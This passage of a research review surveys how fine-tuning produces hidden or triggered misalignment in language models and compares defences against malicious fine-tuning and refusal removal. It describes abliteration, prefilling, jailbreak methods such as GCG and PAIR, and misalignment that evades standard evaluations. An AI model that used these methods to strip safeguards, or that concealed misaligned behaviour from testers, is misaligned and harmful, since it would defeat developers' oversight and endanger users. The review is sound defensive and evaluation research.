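The results from mixing in benign data are the most worrying. Even a small share of benign chat made the model look safe on the usual questions, but when the prompt contained the cue, GPT-4o was almost as misaligned with 20% insecure code in its training data as with 90%. The cue can be a topic rather than a format. When 20% of GPT-4o's training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless, it gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

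Later safety training worked much better than the paper's framing suggests. After training on 10,000 good examples, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, or about ten in 2,400, compared with zero for the untrained model. On this evidence, the training removed nearly all of the conditional misalignment as well. Safety training may work less well for agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat reduced misalignment in chat to zero, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents.

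The teaching result changes how to read Betley and colleagues' security-course control. GPT-4.1, at least, already had some misalignment, which appeared only in response to a similar request. GPT-4o showed almost none, at 0.3%.

For inoculation, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and then tried other system prompts. Misalignment returned under "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant", and across all the prompts it reached 31%. The harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the prompts alone don't explain the misalignment. Tan and colleagues had seen the same effect with "You write secure code".

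In one case, inoculation made the triggered behaviour stronger. GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 shared an unusual format, and when asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the ten resulting models gave that name at most 1% of the time, but restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. The persona also returned at substantial rates when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite. A differently worded inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so the size of this problem depends on the wording.

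An inoculation prompt may protect a model and trigger the unwanted behaviour for the same reason. *Conditional misalignment* cites a small experiment by Bejjani (2026), who fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on risky financial advice with various inoculation prompts. The prompts that protected best by default were also the strongest triggers when Bejjani restored them, with a near-perfect correlation. If that holds generally, choosing prompts by the selection rule from Wichers and colleagues would also select the strongest triggers.

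Reusing an inoculation prompt at test time may not generally make a model behave worse than one trained ordinarily. Wichers and colleagues tested this with their own prompts and found more of the bad behaviour in only two cases, restaurant reviews and a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on cheating solutions. Qwen2-7B and Mixtral cheated about as often as their uninoculated versions, and the Reddit model was less toxic than its uninoculated version. These behaviours are narrower than emergent misalignment, which could explain why the results differ from those for emergent misalignment.

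Two features of reinforcement learning might weaken the trigger: the model learns from its own answers, and it usually writes out its reasoning before answering. *Conditional misalignment* tested both using supervised fine-tuning that taught models to answer trivia questions incorrectly. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment fell from 21.6% to 11.6% under the inoculation prompt and disappeared under similar and opposite prompts. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

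For reasoning, the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. But it also fell to 6.3% in a version where the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the final answers, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Neither experiment shows what happens in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues' 75–90% figure doesn't either, because they measured misalignment without the inoculation prompt.

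### Training the model to ignore the trigger

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use it to try to stop an inoculated model from misbehaving when the inoculation prompt is present. They collect 200 answers from the model with no system prompt, when it behaves well, then fine-tune it to give the same answers when the inoculation prompt is added. In a stricter version, they first discard any answers that a judge labels misaligned, which leaves about 126.

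Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were trained on bad advice about extreme sports with an inoculation prompt. When the prompt was restored after training, 28.9–40.4% of their answers were misaligned. One pass of consistency training brought this rate close to zero, and the rate without the prompt, which was already low, did not change. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions instead lowered the rate only part of the way, so extra training alone does not explain the drop. Results were similar for bad medical and financial advice.

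Gautam and colleagues also tried 17 other prompts, because patching one sentence would be of little use if its paraphrases still worked. For extreme sports, paraphrases and indirect references to the persona produced at most 3% misaligned answers. For medical and financial advice, every prompt except the most direct request for malice produced at most 4% and 2% respectively. These are good results for a repair that takes so little effort. However, the prompts were all related to a trigger the researchers already knew, and the developer of a model trained on mixed data may not know the trigger.

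Consistency training can also make a model less safe on other prompts. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers, then gave it facts meant to make it take on the character of figures such as Hitler or Genghis Khan. On a scale where 100 is safest, the training raised its average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after. They suggest that the model had learned to cooperate with the user, which helps it stay calm but does harm when the user asks for a bad character. It is unclear whether the training also made the model refuse more harmful requests, because one of their tables lists 0.87 as its compliance rate and another lists 0.87 as its refusal rate.

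### Five defences for a fine-tuning provider

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares five defences that a provider could apply to any customer's training job. By its criteria, a good defence prevents broad misalignment, lets the model learn the narrow task even if that task is mildly bad, does not slow learning on harmless tasks, and keeps answers coherent.

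Two of the defences add a penalty to the training error. One penalises differences between the new model's output probabilities and the original's:

*L* = *L*(task) + λ*D*(new, original),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The other penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations. The remaining defences are preventative steering, inoculation with the "evil, malicious" prompt, and interleaving, which mixes in 5% of harmless examples.

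They also designed a better way of choosing the harmless examples. Each candidate gets the score

*s* = (*L*(misaligned) − *L*(aligned)) / (*L*(aligned) + ε),

where *L* is the average prediction error of deliberately misaligned models or of the aligned one, and ε is a small constant that stops very low errors from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models find a good answer much more surprising than the aligned model does. They dropped refusals from the selection because those made the trained models less coherent.

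The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B over insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice, with one training run per dataset.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow bad behaviour | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
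| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues prefer interleaving with selected examples because it blocks broad misalignment while leaving the narrow task intact, but the ranking of defences depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-32B, inoculation cut average misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, about as much as the selected examples, though it interfered more with the narrow task. Leaving the narrow task intact also lets an attack succeed when the customer is an attacker who wants a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

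The KL penalty also interfered with learning a harmless task, in which the meanings of arithmetic symbols were swapped so that a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the swapped problems, but fine-tuning with the penalty reached only 0–1%, presumably because the right answers were so unlike the original model's. The penalty did not reduce performance on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task.

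The only reinforcement-learning test was on school mathematics. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 66% to 91%, and accuracy reached the same level with inoculation or with 5% interleaving. With preventative steering at the strength used elsewhere in the study, accuracy fell to 38%. The test measured how the defences affect accuracy in reinforcement learning, but not whether they prevent misalignment there.

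The preferred defence is a form of data mixing, the method that hid misalignment most effectively in the GPT models. Mixing in carefully selected examples might work better than mixing in random chat. Kaczér and colleagues asked each of the eight usual questions in three formats, which partly tests for hidden misalignment, but a proper test would also add cues from the subject of each training set.

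### Starting from a better-behaved model

A developer could also try to make good behaviour the model's default before any fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

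They tested the models on 4,174 questions that each offer an AI assistant a good and a bad course of action. On questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic text, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. On questions with no matching text, the rates were 40% and 6%, so the model trained on good examples had not just memorised the scenarios. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, giving rates of 31% on the matching questions and 22% on the others. The advantage of training on good examples remained after the usual later training in chat and safety. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad action on 34% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

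That effect persisted through training meant to improve the model, but alignment pretraining reportedly gave no meaningful protection against later narrow fine-tuning on bad data. This would not be surprising, because a low starting rate describes the model's default behaviour, and by the account of inoculation above, training on a bad answer changes the weights more when the model gives that answer a very low probability. Tice and colleagues also saw the well-behaved model get slightly worse during ordinary safety training. They attribute this to safety data that covered misuse and toxic text instead of deception or power-seeking, so even well-meant training can slightly weaken the effect.

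### Never learned, or learned and hidden?

A model can pass the usual evaluation questions because it never learned a behaviour, or because it learned the behaviour but shows it only in some contexts. In the second case, the defence can fail on other prompts, because a user who happens on the right context can bring the behaviour back with a prompt alone.

The most direct way to test whether a defence has only hidden a behaviour is to restore the training context. The tester asks the standard questions with the original inoculation prompt, then with paraphrases of it, prompts that mean the opposite, and harmless prompts that share a few of its words. The tester then asks questions that match the format and subject matter of the training data. The original model and a model trained on good answers should be tested with the same prompts, because many models will act maliciously if told to.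 If a behaviour appears only in the defended model, the model learned it in training and the defence only kept it from showing under the standard questions.

Sampled answers can miss a weak tendency. In their Spanish experiments, Tan and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to prepared answers at each stage of training. The probability of capitalised English rose towards 1, while the probability of ordinary Spanish soon levelled off. A tester could also measure the probabilities of a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question, and would see a change long before the harmful answer appeared in a sample of 100.

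A further check, already used in research on durable suppression, is to retrain both the defended model and the untouched original on a small amount of the original bad data. If the defended model picks up the behaviour much faster, it had probably kept most of it. Equal speed would be expected if the defended model had learned nothing, but it could also mean that the behaviour is easy to learn from scratch. A few thousand examples can produce emergent misalignment, so the comparison needs very small amounts of data to be informative in that case.

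None of these tests can prove that a behaviour is absent. They are much easier for the company that ran the training, because it can write cues from the training data. Someone who downloads the finished model has to guess the cues, and few people would think to try "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

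## Do defences against malicious fine-tuning stop attacks that involve no training?

Most of the evidence suggests that defences against malicious fine-tuning do not stop attacks that involve no training. TAR and SEAM, two well-known defences for open-weight models, leave a model vulnerable to a weight edit that takes no training, and a decoy defence built against that edit gives no protection against jailbreak prompts. In one case, though, training a small model against long simulated fine-tuning attacks also made it much harder to jailbreak.

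### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training. At each step of TAR, the developer simulates 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how the attacked model behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. Training looks for weights θ that minimise

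λ₁ × average of *L*(resist) at attack(θ) + λ₂ × *L*(retain) at θ,

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack and the average runs over several kinds of attack. In the refusal version, *L*(resist) falls as the attacked model comes to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. *L*(retain) protects general ability. It adds the prediction error on ordinary text to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before TAR.

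The choice of *L*(resist) matters a great deal. In a version meant to restrict knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising the attacker's training error made that error very large for only the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible worked throughout the simulated attack.

That version gave TAR's best results. After up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, Llama-3-8B answered 35.2% of biosecurity questions correctly on average, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. The refusal version was much less effective. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

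### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach. SEAM lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but tries to make it ruin the model. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient of the prediction error on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient of the error on harmless ones. A fine-tuning step of size η on harmful data changes the weights by −η*g*ₐ, which changes the error on harmless text by about

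−η(*g*ₐ·*g*ᵦ).

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the dot product is negative and the harmless error rises with every step the attacker takes. SEAM trains the model towards that state by minimising

*L* = *L*(unlearn) + α*L*(refuse) + β cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ).

*L*(unlearn) falls as the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker has to train the model more, which does more damage to it. *L*(refuse) is the prediction error on refusals. The exact gradient of the cosine term would need second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large model, so Wang, Zhu and Wang estimate it by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

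They report a "no-win situation" for the attacker, in which mild fine-tuning leaves the model harmless and intense fine-tuning makes it useless. However, this depends on the attacker following a gradient. TAR's resistance term likewise applies to weights that an attacker has reached by training, and Tamirisa and colleagues state that they consider only fine-tuning attacks, not jailbreaks.

### Resistance to fine-tuning fades

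Whether a defence transfers to other attack routes matters little if it fails against the one it was built for. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and sorted them by the kind of attacker each one assumes. Some guard against limited changes to the weights or activations, and some remove useful information from the activations on harmful text. Others simulate a short attack, as TAR does, or make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behaviour, as SEAM does. In every case the developer plans for a limited attacker and nothing maintains the protection after release, so an attacker can keep training beyond what the developer planned for.

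They tested six of the fifteen defences, though not TAR or SEAM, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each attack used LoRA to train the model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at one of three learning rates. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is a low bar for counting a defence as failed, since the smallest rise was only 0.022 and a defence could prevent most of the harm and still fail. The comparison with undefended models is more worrying. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

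One defence, VAA, did withstand the attack on one model, Zephyr-7B. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model scored only 42.5% on a test of general ability before any attack, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary model. On Qwen3-8B, the attack got past VAA and harmfulness ended at 0.241, but ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%. An attacker wants a model that is still useful, so this loss of ability is a partial success for the defender. Each run used one seed and only three passes, so VAA might also fail on Zephyr under longer training.

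Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who overturned TAR's original results by changing things such as the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or the fine-tuning data.

### Two attacks without training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether an attacker needs to fine-tune. They applied the defences TAR and SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tried abliteration, a weight edit that removes the model's refusal direction, and prefilling, which supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered in three standard test sets.

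| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
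| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM made almost no difference to abliteration, blocking 0.14 of the attack on BeaverTails and less than 0.05 on the other two sets. TAR blocked 0.69 on BeaverTails and 0.36 on AdvBench, so its protection against fine-tuning appears to transfer to this weight edit. Prefilling was a weak attack on this model even without a defence, so we can learn little about either defence from it.

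The TAR model answered 29% of harmful requests on HarmBench before any attack, four times the undefended model's rate. Two tables in the same paper also give different results for abliteration of the TAR model. The first gives 33% on HarmBench and 62% on AdvBench, while the second gives 77% and 68%. The higher HarmBench figure must be closer to the true rate, because ten randomly chosen versions of the edit reached 59% and the full attack includes all ten.

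Kuo and colleagues also counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. When they used only the version that had done best on separate requests, SEAM's rate on BeaverTails was still 58%, but TAR's was 6%, hardly more than its 5% with no attack. Much of TAR's 26% therefore comes from having many tries. A patient attacker can try that many versions, but a fair control would give a harmless edit the same number of tries.

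Some of TAR's resistance to abliteration may also come from the damage it does to the model. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 68.0% for the undefended model, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. The resistance also varies between models. In Gemma 3 1B, abliteration got harmful answers from the TAR version 76% of the time, compared with 93% for the undefended one.

### Refusal protected, knowledge kept

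Kuo and colleagues explain their results by arguing that TAR and SEAM make refusals harder to train away but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, so any other way of removing refusals exposes that knowledge.

The experiment supports this for SEAM. Abliteration adds no information to a model, so any knowledge in an abliterated model's answer to a harmful request was there before. SEAM's unlearning term evidently left that knowledge in place, or at least the ability to write answers that a judge rated harmful. The judge did not check whether the answers were correct, so there is some doubt about how much knowledge survived.

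This account doesn't explain why TAR did better than SEAM, since neither is supposed to have removed the knowledge. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR's rehearsed attacks suppress harmful behaviour more strongly. In their plots, the TAR model's activations also separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly. The plots are suggestive, but this evidence rests on comparing three models by eye, and the loss of general ability is an equally simple explanation.

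### Testing the other direction

Kuo and colleagues then built a defence against abliteration called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It borrows TAR's idea of simulating an attack during training, but the simulated attack is abliteration. ART then changes the weights so that the edited model gets worse at predicting harmful answers. A second loss term keeps the unedited model refusing.

One experiment tested ART, TAR and SEAM against both abliteration and a fine-tuning attack in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Few other experiments measure transfer in both directions.

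| Defence | Fine-tuning success | Abliteration success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR blocked 0.34 of the fine-tuning attack and 0.16 of abliteration, a transfer of about 0.47. ART blocked 0.34 of abliteration and none of the fine-tuning attack, so its transfer was zero. The answer depends on the direction tested, as in the earlier invented example. SEAM blocked too little of the fine-tuning attack (0.04) to give a useful transfer figure. Kuo and colleagues trained it on different data from the original, which may have weakened it.

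Combining TAR with ART gave the best defence against fine-tuning and nearly the best against abliteration, but both attacks still had high success rates. In Gemma 3 1B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

TAR's transfer score is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in this comparison and 26% in the earlier one, although both used BeaverTails requests. Kuo and colleagues had switched to a different judge model for this comparison, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

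### Decoys that appear only after a weight edit

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals, and trains the model so that, once they are gone, it gives harmful-looking answers that are fluent but contain a critical mistake. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has little use for any of them.

The first stage of training minimises

*L* = *L*(decoy) at A(θ) + *L*(refuse) at θ + 2*D*(θ, original),

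where A(θ) is the model under simulated abliteration. Only the first term applies to the attacked model, and it rewards prepared false answers. The other two apply to the model as released. They keep its refusals, and they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* to hold its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. A second stage samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones.

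In a test with a harmless marker phrase, a model produced the phrase mostly when it was in the state in which it had learned it. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce the phrase under simulated abliteration, and the model did so in 0.55% of answers before a real abliteration and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before abliteration and 0.14% after.

Russinovich tested the full defence on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the criteria set in advance. After abliteration, 51–90% of the answers from those seven models contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, 27–84 percentage points more than in undefended models. The defence was weaker against repeated sampling, which produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of tested requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B.

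The defence did not transfer to prompting. Jailbreak prompts got past the defended Qwen3-14B's refusals 98.3% of the time, and 18.6% of the resulting answers had a fatal flaw, compared with 20.0% for the original model. Russinovich intended this, since the loss is designed to preserve the original behaviour in the released model, and a jailbreak doesn't change the released weights. If decoys also appeared under prompting, the model's ordinary behaviour would have changed.

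Other attacks on the weights gave more mixed results. When Russinovich used reinforcement learning to remove the refusals from Qwen3-14B, 53–63% of its answers to new requests were still fatally flawed, compared with 7–8% in undefended controls. The reward favoured detailed, compliant answers such as the decoys. Fine-tuning an abliterated model on accurate but harmless text cut the rate of fatal flaws from 83.4% to 42.4%, but did not make correct details more common. Fine-tuning it on another model's hazardous answers cut the rate to 29.5%, because the attacker was supplying the missing information.

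The defence creates an unusual risk that someone who downloads a modified copy in good faith will get confident falsehoods. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have made a hazard worse, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

### PATCHER and jailbreak prompts

The best evidence for transfer comes from PATCHER, a defence introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Like TAR, it rehearses harmful fine-tuning, but for 300 steps at a time instead of 64. Doing that afresh for every update would be very slow. PATCHER instead records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses it for the next 1,000 updates. The defender minimises

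*L* = α*L*(safe) at θ + δ + (1 − α)*L*(safe) at θ,

where *L*(safe) is the prediction error on safe answers and α is 0.5. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and after the simulated attack has moved its weights.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with no earlier safety training. After an attack that fine-tuned every weight on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics, the model answered 18.2% of AdvBench requests when defended with PATCHER and 56.0% when given ordinary refusal training on the same data. Further experiments tried three kinds of jailbreak on models that had not been attacked by fine-tuning. GCG searches automatically for text to add to a request, ICA puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt, and PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request. These experiments also tested latent adversarial training (LAT), a defence against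 prompt attacks that trains a model with disturbed activations.

| Defence | GCG | ICA | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| TAR | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| LAT | 47.0% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| PATCHER | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

PATCHER did far better than LAT against GCG and about as well against ICA and PAIR, although LAT was designed for such attacks. Measured against ordinary refusal training, PATCHER blocked 0.68 of the fine-tuning attack, 0.72 of GCG, 0.88 of ICA and 0.44 of PAIR. Its transfer is therefore 1.07 to GCG, 1.30 to ICA and 0.65 to PAIR. Refusal training works as a sham control because both models had 15,000 updates on safe answers, but only PATCHER's training included attacks.

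Of these attacks, ICA comes closest to testing transfer from fine-tuning to in-context learning, and the result is encouraging. But ICA was weak even without the defence, and it tests whether examples can break refusals, not whether they can install a new behaviour. PAIR still succeeded more than half the time. The jailbreak results also come from one small model and have no error bars, whereas the main fine-tuning results cover five seeds.

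PATCHER also does not fully block fine-tuning, the attack it was designed to stop. Using a different optimiser raised the attacker's average success rate to 44.9%, and LoRA fine-tuning at a higher learning rate raised it above 60%. When the harmful examples came from a dataset unlike the one used to train PATCHER, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 71.4%, only slightly below the 76.1% for ordinary refusal training.

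### Why PATCHER might transfer when TAR and SEAM did not

PATCHER's developers suggest that training against large changes to the weights makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input. A single layer shows why that is possible. If the layer multiplies its input *x* by weights *W*, changing the weights by δ gives

(*W* + δ)*x* = *Wx* + δ*x*,

and changing the input by ε gives

*W*(*x* + ε) = *Wx* + *W*ε.

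In both cases, later layers receive *Wx* plus a disturbance. If the disturbances δ*x* and *W*ε are alike, a model that has learned to refuse despite the first may also refuse despite the second. SEAM doesn't offer this benefit, because it constrains the direction of gradients and doesn't train the model to refuse under disturbance.

TAR does train for refusal after the weights change, so this reasoning should apply to it too. The difference could be the length of the simulated attacks. PATCHER gave little protection against fine-tuning when its simulated attacks lasted 50 steps, and improved quickly as they grew to 300. But the PATCHER paper reports jailbreak results only for the finished defence, so we don't know whether longer simulated attacks also made it resist prompts. PATCHER and TAR also use different losses, and PATCHER trains on safe answers at the unattacked weights throughout.

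The TAR model in this comparison was also a poor example of the method. After fine-tuning, it answered 91.2% of AdvBench requests, far more than the model with ordinary refusal training, so it had no protection against fine-tuning that could transfer to other attacks. PATCHER's developers had trained it with 250 updates to match the other methods' training budgets. The official TAR version of Llama-3-8B answered 80.8% of AdvBench requests after fine-tuning, compared with 90.7% for the model with ordinary refusal training, but it again did worse on BeaverTails.

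The two sets of experiments also differ in their starting points and attacks. Kuo and colleagues began with a model that already refused most harmful requests, which leaves less room for a defence to improve on ordinary training. Their most effective attack was abliteration, which the PATCHER experiments did not include. Abliteration changes the weights, so the argument about disturbances gives some reason to expect PATCHER to help. But abliteration removes one chosen direction, and PATCHER trains only against the changes that fine-tuning produces, so a PATCHER model could resist jailbreaks and still stop refusing harmful requests after a single edit.

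## Do defences against prompts and activation attacks stop malicious fine-tuning?

Defences against prompts and activation attacks mostly fail to stop malicious fine-tuning. Circuit breakers, for example, cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14.7% to 1.4%. After harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on the protected model and 72.5% on the unprotected one. Training a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer transfers somewhat better, but an attacker can still overcome it with fine-tuning.

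### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aim to disrupt the activations behind harmful answers instead of blocking particular attacks. Many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but they argue that the activations producing it don't depend on the attack used, so disrupting them should work against any attack. They therefore call the method "attack-agnostic", which, taken literally, includes fine-tuning attacks.

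The developer trains a copy of the model with LoRA and keeps the original for comparison. The training data consists of harmful answers on one side and ordinary conversations, with some refusals, on the other. A safe model refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues delete the request and have the model process the harmful answer alone. If *h* is the original model's activations and *h*′ the copy's, training minimises

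*c*₁ × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) on harmful text + *c*₂ × |*h* − *h*′| on ordinary text.

The first term reaches zero when the copy's activations on harmful text are perpendicular to the original's, so later layers no longer receive the input needed to continue the answer. The second term preserves ordinary behaviour. During training, *c*₁ falls to half its starting value while *c*₂ rises from zero to that level, so most of the disruption happens early.

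The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each attack got Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer. The embedding attack alters the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. Typed text can't do this, so the attacker needs the weights.

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.94 |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.60 |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.96 |
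| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 0.88 |
| Activation steering | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.90 |

The model's conversation score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Zou and colleagues also compared Mistral-7B with circuit breakers to a related model adversarially trained against GCG. The adversarially trained model did slightly better against GCG (7.8% versus 11.2% for circuit breakers) but much worse against prefilling (46.9% versus 4.9%). The argument for acting on activations is therefore well supported for attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

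The claim that circuit breakers block embedding attacks has less support once the attacker adapts. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and reached 100% success against the circuit-breaker models.

There is also a reason to doubt that circuit breakers would survive fine-tuning. The loss asks for perpendicular activations, which is not the same as activations with no information in them. Suppose *R* is a rotation that turns every vector by 90 degrees, and the protected model computes *Rh* wherever the original computed *h*. The cosine is then zero and the loss is satisfied, but nothing has been lost. If the next layer multiplied its input by *W*, changing its weights to *WR*ᵀ gives

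*WR*ᵀ(*Rh*) = *Wh*,

and the harmful answer comes back in full. A prompt can't make that change, but fine-tuning can. Real circuit breakers probably do something messier than a clean rotation, so this shows only that a model can meet the training objective and remain easy to repair.

### Latent adversarial training and ReFAT

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes LAT, which trains a model under the most damaging internal disturbances that a search can find. Split the model at one layer, so that *f* turns the prompt *x* into activations and *g* turns those activations into an answer. For each harmful request, a gradient search looks for a disturbance δ, no longer than a set limit ε, that pushes the model towards a prepared harmful answer. The developer then adjusts the weights to minimise

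*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*),

where *y* is a safe answer. The model learns to give the safe answer despite the disturbance, and a separate set of harmless examples protects its ordinary ability.

ReFAT, from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), replaces the search with a single kind of disturbance. It projects the refusal direction out of the activations while the model trains on refusals, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the developer recomputes it every few steps from a fresh sample of harmful and harmless requests. This takes a few extra forward passes, far less computation than a gradient search. The projection is applied only during training, not when people use the finished model. In the paper, the missing direction stands in for the worst prompt an attacker could write, but the method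 also simulates abliteration, much as ART does.

The argument about disturbances from the PATCHER experiments also applies in reverse, so training against disturbed activations might help against changed weights. However, LAT only covers disturbances up to ε, and fine-tuning has no such limit. An attacker also keeps training until the model gives the harmful answer, and can change the weights that LAT trained to withstand disturbances.

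### What TamperBench found

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench partly because each group had tested its defence differently. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and TAR, they used the weights released by each method's inventors, so poor reimplementation can't explain the results. The fifth defence, CRL, is a contrastive version of circuit breaking that pulls the activations for different harmful prompts close together, which should keep the model from answering any of them in detail.

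Full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text from books are the two accidental attacks. The same two methods applied to harmful examples are the obvious malicious ones. Another attack uses harmful examples in French, and three "jailbreak-tuning" attacks train on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak. The last is the embedding attack.

For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations, varying settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Hossain and colleagues kept the configuration with the highest harmfulness score among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without this limit, the search lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model so damaged would be little help to an attacker. The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT,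 runs from 0 to 1 and is based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

Every one of the 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74.

| Attack | Average score across models |
|---|---|
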